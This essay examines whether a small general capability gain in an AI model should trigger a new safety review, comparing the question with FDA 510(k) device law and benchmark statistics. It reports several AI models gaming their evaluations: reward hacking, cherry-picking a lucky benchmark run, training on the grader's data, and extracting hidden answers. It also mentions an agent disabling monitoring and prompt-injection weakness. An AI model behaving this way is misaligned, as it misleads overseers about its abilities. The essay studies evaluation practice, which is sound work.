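# Whether a general capability gain alone should count as a risk-relevant change in an AI model

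## What the question asks

Before releasing a large AI model, companies test its capacity to do serious harm and write down why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep changing the model after that, and a new version may follow within weeks. Each time, someone has to decide whether the earlier reasoning still applies.

Suppose a developer has finished a new version of a model whose safety it reviewed some months ago. The new version scores two points higher than the old one on a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score (the Epoch Capabilities Index is one example). Its tools, customers, filters and monitoring will be the same. Nobody has yet tested it for anything dangerous. The person in charge of the release can apply the old review to the new version, ask for a day or two of quick tests, or order a full review, which means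 a complete risk assessment with expert testing and a written judgement on the safeguards.

Anthropic faced roughly this choice in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety document for the update, describes the improvements as incremental and notes that the company's policy at the time did not require new evaluations for catastrophic risk. Anthropic ran automated evaluations anyway but skipped the trials with human participants. The undramatic results are a good example of what a small general gain looks like.

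### Capability, domains and thresholds

General capability is how well a model performs across many ordinary tasks, such as answering science questions, repairing software or following a long set of instructions. A general capability gain is a rise in that performance, as measured by general benchmarks. A domain evaluation tests a single ability that bears on risk. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Opus 4 solved 16. (A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.) On one long virology task, the score fell from 0.72 for Opus 4 to 0.67 for Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributed the newer model's lower scores to ordinary fluctuation, and the two-challenge gain on Cybench may also be fluctuation.

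Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. A student gains little from a model that recites a laboratory protocol they could find in a textbook, but much more from one that can work out why their experiment has failed three times. Uplift matters most for misuse risk, the risk that people use the model to cause serious harm. For example, a criminal might use the model to write working malware that they could not write alone.

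Autonomy risk comes from what a model does on its own initiative, or from its automating AI research. An agent might switch off monitoring that blocks it from finishing a task, or a model might do so much of a laboratory's research that new models arrive faster than anyone can check them. The tests for the second risk resemble engineering exams. On a hard set of 42 software problems, Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4, compared with 16.6 for Opus 4. But in an exercise on speeding up low-level code, its best result was a 58-fold speedup, compared with 73-fold for Opus 4.

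A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It also had two thresholds for biology. The lower was the ability to significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, and the higher was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A small gain could therefore matter more than a large one if it takes a model across a threshold, since even a large gain may change nothing for a model that is still far below.

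### What else risk depends on

Capability is one input to risk. Developers who follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also examine a model's propensities and affordances, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Propensities, or dispositions, are what a model tends to do, such as make things up, as distinct from what it can do. Affordances include the degree of human oversight over the model. Safeguards and access also affect risk. For example, a model available only to vetted hospitals poses a different misuse risk from the same model available to anyone with a credit card.

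A crude formula makes the point for misuse:

expected harm = attempts × share that get real help × added chance of success × damage per success

The number of attempts to cause harm with a model depends on access to it, and the share of those attempts that get help depends on the model's dispositions and safeguards. Uplift is how much that help raises the chance of success. A general capability gain would mainly affect uplift.

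In simulated conversations built around extreme scenarios, Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often than its predecessor. If the same reduction held in real use, the formula's share of attackers who get help would fall to three quarters of its former value, and the added chance of success would have to rise by a third to bring expected harm back to its earlier level. This calculation is too simple, because real attackers retry and rephrase, and a more capable model may be easier or harder to persuade. Still, the formula allows a new version to be both more capable and less risky.

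A model's dispositions can also get worse in ways that a capability index would not measure. One example is reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task by a trick, such as writing code that outputs the expected answer without computing it. On coding problems that invite this, Anthropic's classifier detected it 12% of the time for Opus 4.1 and 9% of the time for Opus 4. The average over all reward-hacking tests was the same for both, but the company thought Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more prone to reward hacking in real use.

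So the model's dispositions may also have changed in the opening case, even though it specifies "no other known change". The developer can keep tools, customers and filters the same, but it can't hold dispositions constant in the same way, because a new version usually comes from further training, and training that raises benchmark scores may also change what the model tends to do. Retraining is the reason to check dispositions, so a retrained version would need the same check even if its score hadn't changed.

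### The medical-device rule behind the question

Reusing an old review for a slightly altered product has a long history in American medical device law. Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers low- to moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market. The manufacturer must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before selling the device and show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate.

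FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the conditions. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness", and the manufacturer's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. One of the agency's examples is a knee implant with a new coating. The coating's chemistry differs from that of the predicate, but regulators would ask the same questions about both implants: whether the body tolerates the material and whether the coating affects how the implant holds in the bone. The manufacturer can therefore answer with data and stay on the 510(k) route.

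The 510(k) standard is comparative, so the FDA relies in part on what it has already concluded about the predicate device. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts this with premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, where the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

After a device is cleared, the manufacturer can still change it, but some changes require a new submission. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), as reproduced by FindLaw, these are major changes in intended use and any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The word "could" extends the rule to changes whose effects are uncertain. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer first considers why it made the change. If it intended to significantly improve safety or effectiveness, it will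 probably have to submit. Otherwise, it assesses whether the change creates a new risk or significantly modifies an existing one. The rule covers improvements as well as changes that make the device worse. If the assessment concludes that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must submit even if the device passes routine tests.

If the change does not meet the test, the manufacturer records its reasoning and proceeds. It compares each later change with the device as FDA last cleared it, to guard against many small changes adding up to a large one.

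The comparison with medical devices first becomes difficult at intended use, which is hard to define for a general AI model. One question in FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is whether new software could significantly affect performance "directly associated with the intended use". For a glucose meter, that performance is clearly the measurement of glucose. If a general model's intended use is whatever customers ask of it, every capability gain affects that use and every release needs a new submission. If its intended use is what the developer's terms of service permit, greater skill at writing malware falls outside it and never triggers a submission. Whoever writes the label therefore decides which gains count. The intent test works no better, because developers mostly release new versions to make their models more effective, so most releases would meet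 it.

A deeper mismatch is that device law treats effectiveness as the benefit to the patient, to be weighed against the chance of injury, whereas the harm in AI misuse comes from the model working well for the wrong person. The two requirements in "as safe and effective as the last one" can therefore conflict, because a more effective model can also be less safe.

Probability is also hard to estimate. FDA notes that manufacturers cannot use traditional statistics to find the probability of a software failure, and tells them to judge risk by severity alone where they cannot estimate the overall probability of harm. Under that rule, almost any change to a model whose worst case is a biological weapon would look significant.

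The same reasoning applies to AI. The earlier finding still holds for whatever has stayed the same, and the developer must provide evidence about any differences that could matter.

### What "count" can mean

People who argue over whether a two-point gain "counts" are often making different claims.

One claim is that a general capability gain is evidence that justifies spending an afternoon, or a few days, checking whether anything relevant to risk has changed. A much stronger claim is that the gain is enough to justify a full review, even with no other sign of trouble. A third claim, about the facts rather than what anyone should do, is that the gain is itself an increase in risk, so the new version is more dangerous than the old one whether or not anyone examines it.

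US medical device law distinguishes fairly well between requiring a review of a change and finding that the change made the device worse. Manufacturers must assess and document every design change. They must also make a new submission to FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a neighbouring rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the submission must include data showing that the manufacturer has considered the consequences of the change. FDA then decides whether the changed device is as safe and effective as its predicate.

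A capability gain can raise risk by too little to justify the reviewers' time on a full review. It can also leave risk unchanged while giving good reason to doubt that risk is unchanged. A brief check is easier to justify than a full review largely because it costs less. Suppose a screen, meaning a short and mostly automated set of tests, costs a fiftieth as much as a full review and catches half of the problems that the review would catch. The screen is then worth running when the chance of a problem is only one twenty-fifth of the chance that would justify the full review. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures the threshold for a screen is well below the threshold for a full review.

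### Three positions

On one view, only changes in a dangerous domain count, because harm comes through particular abilities that a developer can test directly. A general capability index averages those abilities with unrelated ones such as poetry and tax law, so a two-point rise may come entirely from better tax advice. Opus 4.1 fits this view reasonably well, since it improved generally while its biology results were mixed and mostly flat. A congressional committee took a similar position on medical devices in 1976. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* repeats a passage in which the committee wanted officials to read "substantially equivalent" narrowly where safety required it, and less narrowly where the differences were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

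The practical difficulty with this view is that somebody has to run the domain evaluations on the new version to learn whether it has improved in any dangerous domain, and they need a reason to run them. A person who holds this view may therefore still need to treat the general gain as that reason. The view also relies on the domain evaluations being good enough, and some become uninformative as models improve. Anthropic gave low priority to tests on which its models already scored near the top, because it could no longer learn anything from them.

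The opposing view is that every general capability gain counts. Nearly every hard task draws on general ability, and harmful projects are long series of ordinary tasks, such as reading papers, fixing code, planning and noticing mistakes. A model slightly better at each task could be noticeably better at the whole project. A general gain also affects dangers that evaluators haven't thought to test for. And because nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies in index points, nobody can say in advance that a particular two-point gain is harmless.

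This is a strong case for treating a capability gain as evidence, but a weaker one for requiring a full review each time, because nearly every release would then need one. Medical device makers raised a similar objection when FDA tried in 2011 to update its guidance on changes to devices. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), industry claimed that submissions would grow exponentially, and Congress withdrew the draft the following year. Industry had an obvious interest in saying so, but FDA itself accepts that more oversight than a device warrants draws staff away from high-risk and novel devices. AI developers also have a limited supply of expert testers.

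Under a middle position, the amount of testing would depend on the size of the gain. A gain of half a point on a general index might call for a note in the file, two points for a screen, and ten points for a full review. The FDA similarly expects more evidence the more a device differs from its predicate, but only if the differences affect, or may affect, safety or effectiveness. Applying that condition to AI models brings back the dispute between the other two views, because someone still has to judge how much capability in biology, hacking or autonomous work a point on the index represents, and whether that relationship is steady enough to base a testing schedule on.

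## Measuring the size of a general gain

A testing schedule based on index points works only if evaluators can measure those points. Gains of one or two points are close to the limit of what current tests can detect, and a change in how the test is run can easily shift the score by more than that.

### How a capability index works

Within a few years, and often within months, the best models score near the top of most benchmarks, which then no longer separate them. Developers move to harder tests, so an old model and a new one may have few results in common. An index makes them comparable by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, on a single scale.

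Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a simple formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and a modest gain in capability takes a model from failing most tasks to passing most of them.

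Fitting the formula means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores do little harm as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. A model gets a high capability estimate by scoring well on benchmarks where other models score poorly.

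The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to grade people who took different tests. Item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, but developers often don't publish those, so ECI uses each benchmark's average score instead. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding any information.

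### What a point means

The formula depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Stretching the scale would also leave them unchanged if the slopes were flattened to match. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

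How much a one-point gain raises a model's benchmark score depends on its current score. Suppose two models ten points apart score 50% and 73% on a benchmark. A two-point gain would lift a model from 50% to 55%, but would lift a model at 95% only to about 96%.

ECI points can also be roughly converted into working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon when ECI launched. At that rate, two points would lengthen it by about a third. Ho and colleagues found a strong relationship between their capability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. But a relationship that holds across several years of models may be of little use for comparing two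 neighbouring versions, because the scatter around the line can be larger than the gap between them.

A point also doesn't measure any particular skill, because the formula gives each model a single capability value, while real models are better at some skills than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, which would help show which skills had improved.

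Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even when nobody has retested it. A comparison of two versions should therefore use values from the same fit, with the same settings. In one of Epoch AI's tables, GPT-5 unexpectedly scores slightly higher at medium reasoning effort (150.00) than at high effort (149.63). In the same table, upgrading from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 raises the score by 0.2 points without extended reasoning and by 0.7 points with it, although Opus 4.1 also had a larger reasoning budget. Turning on extended reasoning in Opus 4.1 raises the score by 2.0 points, several times as much as the upgrade.

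### The 1.4 points of Opus 4.8

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic calibrated it on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Few of the internal benchmarks overlap with public results, so AECI and ECI values are not comparable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the model a score of 155.5. The previous version, Opus 4.7, scored 154.1, and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.8 score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 at earlier launches, and gave the other two models' scores on the same smaller set. The text gives no margin of error for any of the three scores.

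Using the same evaluations for all three models was the right choice, because a test that inflates the scores of Claude models in general inflates them all alike. But 11 evaluations is a small sample. Suppose each evaluation alone implied its own gain for Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7, and that these gains averaged 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 3. The 95% interval for the average would run from about −0.6 to 3.4. With 25 evaluations and the same spread, it would run from 0.2 to 2.6. The standard deviation is invented, and the real index weights some evaluations more than others, but the example shows that an average gain of 1.4 points can be doubtful with 11 evaluations even if it would be convincing with 25.

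Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all of its capability evaluations, which would be unlikely if the two were equally capable. It is therefore fairly certain that Opus 4.8 is more capable, but unclear by how much. Anthropic based its own conclusion less on the 1.4-point gain than on Opus 4.8 being less capable than Mythos Preview, whose review it treated as covering the weaker model.

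The choice of benchmarks is probably a bigger problem than the fitting. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers some reassurance about the fitting. It estimated the difficulty of individual questions from the answers of 12 models, then repeated the estimate with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. But Anthropic names benchmark selection as the greatest uncertainty in AECI, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It calculates its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time. This captures the effect of dropping tests Anthropic already has, but not of adding tests it never included.

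### How many questions a small gain needs

Each benchmark is itself only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. Suppose the old version answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and the new version answers 82% of a different 500. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.025

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 4.9 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

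The number of questions needed follows from the same formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18)/0.02² ≈ 6,000

questions for each version. Few benchmarks are anywhere near that size. Anthropic's set of Cybench hacking challenges has 35, and CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, has 1,507 tasks.

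Giving both versions the same questions makes the estimate of the gain much more precise. On most questions, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the comparison depends on the rest. Suppose the versions disagree on 50 of 500 questions, with the new version right on 30 and the old one right on 20. The gain is still two points, but the interval shrinks from ±4.9 to about ±2.8. If they disagree on only 20, split 15 to 5, it shrinks to about ±1.7 and no longer includes zero. When the versions disagree on a tenth of the questions, about 2,000 questions are enough to detect a two-point gain, a third of the number needed for separate samples. Successive versions of one model family probably agree often, so developers have good reason to keep the old version and run it alongside the new one.

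A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Reporting only the best run lets the noise raise the score, which tends to increase with the number of attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did this in its own work. Asked to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code in search of a lucky time. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. A company can make the same mistake less obviously if it compares the best run of a new version with the best run of an old one, particularly if it ran the new version more often.

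### When "no difference" is good enough

Finding no significant difference between the versions is not enough to justify reusing an old review, because the test may have been too small to detect a gain. In the 500-question example, the interval includes both zero and a gain of 6.9 points, so 500 questions were too few to tell whether the versions differ.

The argument also rewards poor testing. A developer who runs 50 questions is much less likely to find a difference than one who runs 5,000, so the least careful developer could most easily claim that nothing had changed.

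An equivalence margin reverses the incentive, because a small or noisy test makes it harder to dismiss a gain. Before testing, the developer states the largest gain that would not affect its decision, for example three points. It can then claim that any gain is unimportant only if the whole interval lies below three. Margins for drugs and medical devices usually address the risk that a new product might be worse, but here the concern is that the new version might be better, so the upper end of the interval matters. The 500-question test fails because its interval extends to 6.9, and the developer would need to collect enough data to narrow the interval to pass.

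The amount of data needed depends on how close the true gain is to the margin. If both versions have a true score of 80%, showing that any gain is below three points takes about 2,800 separate questions per version for an 80% chance of success. If the new version is really two points better, showing this takes about 24,000. With a margin of two index points, the invented figures for Opus 4.8 would also fail to show that the gain is below the margin, even with 25 evaluations, because the interval would reach 2.6.

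The margin above which a gain counts as risk-relevant depends on how close the model already is to a capability threshold, so statistics can't determine it. But a developer that writes the margin down before testing at least can't choose it to fit the result.

### Test conditions can outweigh the gain

All of these calculations assume that both versions took the same test under the same conditions. In 2026, changes in conditions moved some scores far more than a typical upgrade does.

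The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it sees and remembers. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but at the same "high" setting Astra still scored 54.8% with Standard and 99.9% with Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost less than half as much to produce.

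OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect two months earlier. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure but also a fair argument for it, since ChatGPT and its coding product use those settings.

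Comparing scores across the two harnesses produces the worst errors. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press coverage, including TNW's own, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the gain was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. If the real gain had been two points, the mismatch would have hidden it.

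Older models can also catch up when the harness improves. Anthropic reports that, in an exercise in speeding up low-level code, the best speedup in the standard harness was 190-fold for Claude Opus 4.6 and 399-fold for Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold in an experimental harness. A developer should run both versions in the same harness to find out whether the new one is more capable, and run each in the best harness available for it to find out what users can now do. The second comparison may show that the old version can now do more than its review covered, even without retraining.

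The measured size of a gain can also depend heavily on the scoring rules. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

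By Epoch's rough conversion, going from 11.3 to 270 hours corresponds to a gain of over 20 ECI points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The conversion probably doesn't hold at such lengths, and METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It instead judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right, but such a judgement could not show whether one version was two points better than the last.

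Ordinary mistakes in evaluations also make gains harder to measure. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of their available context, the amount of text a model can work with at once, and reran the affected evaluations for Opus 4.6. It also found that its grading of Cybench had marked some successful answers as wrong. Neither error had anything to do with the models, but if Anthropic had fixed either one between versions and compared the new score with the old published one, the difference could have looked like a capability gain.

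### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark can hide a real gain when scores are near its maximum. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of Anthropic's Cybench challenges in each of ten trials, and a model twice as good at hacking would get the same score. Anthropic dropped Cybench from the Opus 4.8 evaluations for this reason. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, so Astra's successor will have almost no room to improve on these newer tests.

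A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. One score is more than double the other, but both models failed almost everything.

An index can combine easy and hard benchmarks, so it is less prone to saturation than any single test, but it still needs some benchmarks hard enough for the newest models. Most of the benchmarks behind AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gives as a reason for the large uncertainty in the model's score. Small gains are therefore hardest to measure in the newest models, whose gains matter most for safety.

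Contamination has the opposite effect and makes gains appear where there are none. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Comparing two versions doesn't remove the bias, because the newer one was often trained on more recent data, which may contain more of the answers.

Gains on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified are hard to interpret. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.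 A model that starts passing these problems may have become better at programming, or it may have memorized the fix that the faulty test accepts.

Developers can remove test problems whose answers a model might have memorised. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic did this for SWE-bench, and the model kept its advantage however strict the filter was. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination. Filtering makes it less likely that memorisation explains a large gain, but it doesn't fix faulty tests. It also leaves a smaller sample, which makes a two-point gain even harder to detect.

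A model can also find the answers during the test. In one of Anthropic's forecasting exercises, Mythos Preview located the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic detected this and excluded the affected runs from the final scores.

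## Choosing the earlier version to compare with

A capability gain is measured against an earlier version, and a developer that updates its models every few weeks has several to choose from. It can compare a new version with the one it replaces, the last version that had a full review, or the most capable model it has already reviewed. The choice of this reference version can determine whether a gain looks alarming or trivial.

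Whether Claude Opus 4.8 looks like an advance depends on which earlier model it is compared with. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives 50 kinds of crash from an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working attack. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded about seven times as often as its predecessor, but only about an eighth as often as the strongest model Anthropic had reviewed.

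### What each comparison can show

The predecessor is the easiest model to compare with. It is usually still running, so the developer can give both versions the same questions in the same harness and detect small differences. It is also the right reference for measuring how the latest round of training changed a model's dispositions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, although its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A comparison with a much older model could have missed this decline if improvements in between had outweighed it. The weakness of comparing only with the predecessor is that the developer has to assume the predecessor was safe.

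Comparing with the last fully reviewed version captures everything that has changed since experts last looked. It is harder to do well because tests go out of date. By the time of Opus 5, Anthropic had dropped both CyberGym and Cybench. A developer that wants to measure the full change has to keep the old model and run it on the newer tests.

The most capable reviewed model is the reference for whether the new version can do anything that reviewers haven't already considered. Anthropic's policy relies on this comparison. It requires a published risk analysis, Anthropic explains, when a model is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks". This suits a company that sells large and small models side by side, because a small model can improve a lot and still do nothing new. But it also means that gains below the strongest model don't count. A series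 of modest upgrades could take a weak, widely used model almost to the level of the strongest one without ever meeting the condition. (Anthropic can publish an analysis voluntarily, and it has done so for models that may not have required one.)

### How small gains add up

Epoch AI's 2026 table of model scores contains a real example of gains accumulating. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released a series of models that each beat the company's previous best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose GPT-5 had received a full review, and a gain of four points or more required another. The table below applies this hypothetical rule in two ways. It doesn't describe how OpenAI decided what to review.

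| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over the model before | Gain over the last full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 (new review) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
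| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 6.6 (new review) |

No release gains four points over the model just before it, so with that comparison the review of GPT-5 would still apply to GPT-5.5 Pro. Comparing each release with the last fully reviewed model instead would trigger new full reviews for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

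The total gain is 11.3 points. If METR's time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, the last model could handle tasks nearly five times as long as the first could. No single step from one model to the next would have increased that length by much more than half.

The result doesn't depend on counting the Pro versions, which are more expensive to run. Without them, and with GPT-5.1 put back in (its score of 149.8 was not a record), the largest step is 3.9 points, and the predecessor rule again flags no release. The other rule flags GPT-5.3 Codex, which is 5.9 points above GPT-5. The definition of a version affects which release gets reviewed, but the predecessor rule misses the entire increase either way.

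Comparing each model with its immediate predecessor also favors developers that release often. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a developer that releases every six weeks gains about 1.6 points each time and never reaches the four-point trigger, while one that releases twice a year gains seven points each time and always needs a full review, though both make the same progress over the year. If gains were measured from the last full review instead, either developer would need a new one about every three and a half months, or at its next release after that.

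Scores are still uncertain when a developer measures from the last review. In the exercise, GPT-5.5 misses the trigger by less than a tenth of a point, but Epoch AI's interval for its score runs from 156.4 to 165.9. The scores are too uncertain to establish that GPT-5.5 fell short of the trigger and GPT-5.2 Pro crossed it. This causes no problem here, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day and one review could cover both. In general, a developer should treat a model that narrowly misses the trigger as if it had met it.

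Comparing with a much earlier version also makes it easier to mix up editions of the index. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 154.7 in the table above but between 152 and 153 in another table from Epoch AI. A developer that recorded the lower score and compared it with a later model's score from the edition used above would overstate the gain by about two points.

The last model to receive a full review is a much better reference than the immediate predecessor for deciding when to review again. This works only if the reviewers examined that model directly. If they mainly compared it with an older one, small changes can again add up unnoticed, this time from one full review to the next.

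### Chains of cleared medical devices

Medical device law has this problem of gradual drift. A manufacturer can limit drift within its own device by comparing each change with the version FDA last cleared, but this doesn't limit drift across devices. FDA may have cleared that version because it resembled an earlier device, called a predicate, and may have cleared the predicate because it resembled a still earlier one. Even if every comparison in the chain is reasonable, the last device may be quite unlike the first, and possibly nobody has tested any of them in patients.

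Differences too small for any single comparison to detect can compound into a large one over a chain of comparisons. If each device were 3% more likely to fail than its predicate (the earlier device it was compared with), an ordinary study would not detect the increase, but after 20 clearances the failure rate would be 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8 times the original.

The best-known case is the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold it in the United States after FDA cleared it through the 510(k) process without requiring a clinical trial. The metal surfaces shed debris that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received them. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed the implant replaced within five years.

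Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, through FDA's public records and found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The case shows that a long record of clearances can contain very little evidence about the final product, though one case can't show how often such chains lead to a bad product.

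The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, made a more general criticism in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report commissioned by FDA. Many chains begin with devices sold before the 1976 device law, and FDA had never systematically assessed those devices for safety and effectiveness. Showing that a new device is equivalent to one of them therefore doesn't show that the new device is safe. The institute recommended replacing 510(k), but FDA kept it. The institute also said that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe.

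Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) later examined whether problems pass from predicate to successor. Their paper, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, covers 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. About 44% of those with identifiable predicates had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate had roughly six times the risk of such a recall. Some of that association probably comes from the type of device, because ventilators and infusion pumps can kill when they fail, and a new ventilator will naturally name an old one as its predicate. But a sixfold difference is large enough that a reviewer should at least check what has happened to the predicate since FDA cleared it.

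The defence of 510(k) is that it usually works. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that well under 1% of 510(k) submissions had led to a Class I recall. Many recalls also result from manufacturing faults, which a clinical trial of the design wouldn't have caught. Requiring a trial for every new screw length or catheter coating would delay useful improvements and use money and volunteers needed to test riskier devices. Recall counts understate harm, because somebody has to notice a failure and trace it to the device, but the low rate still makes it hard to argue that comparison is a bad method in general. It worked poorly for the ASR XL because the chain of comparisons was long and added no direct evidence about patients.

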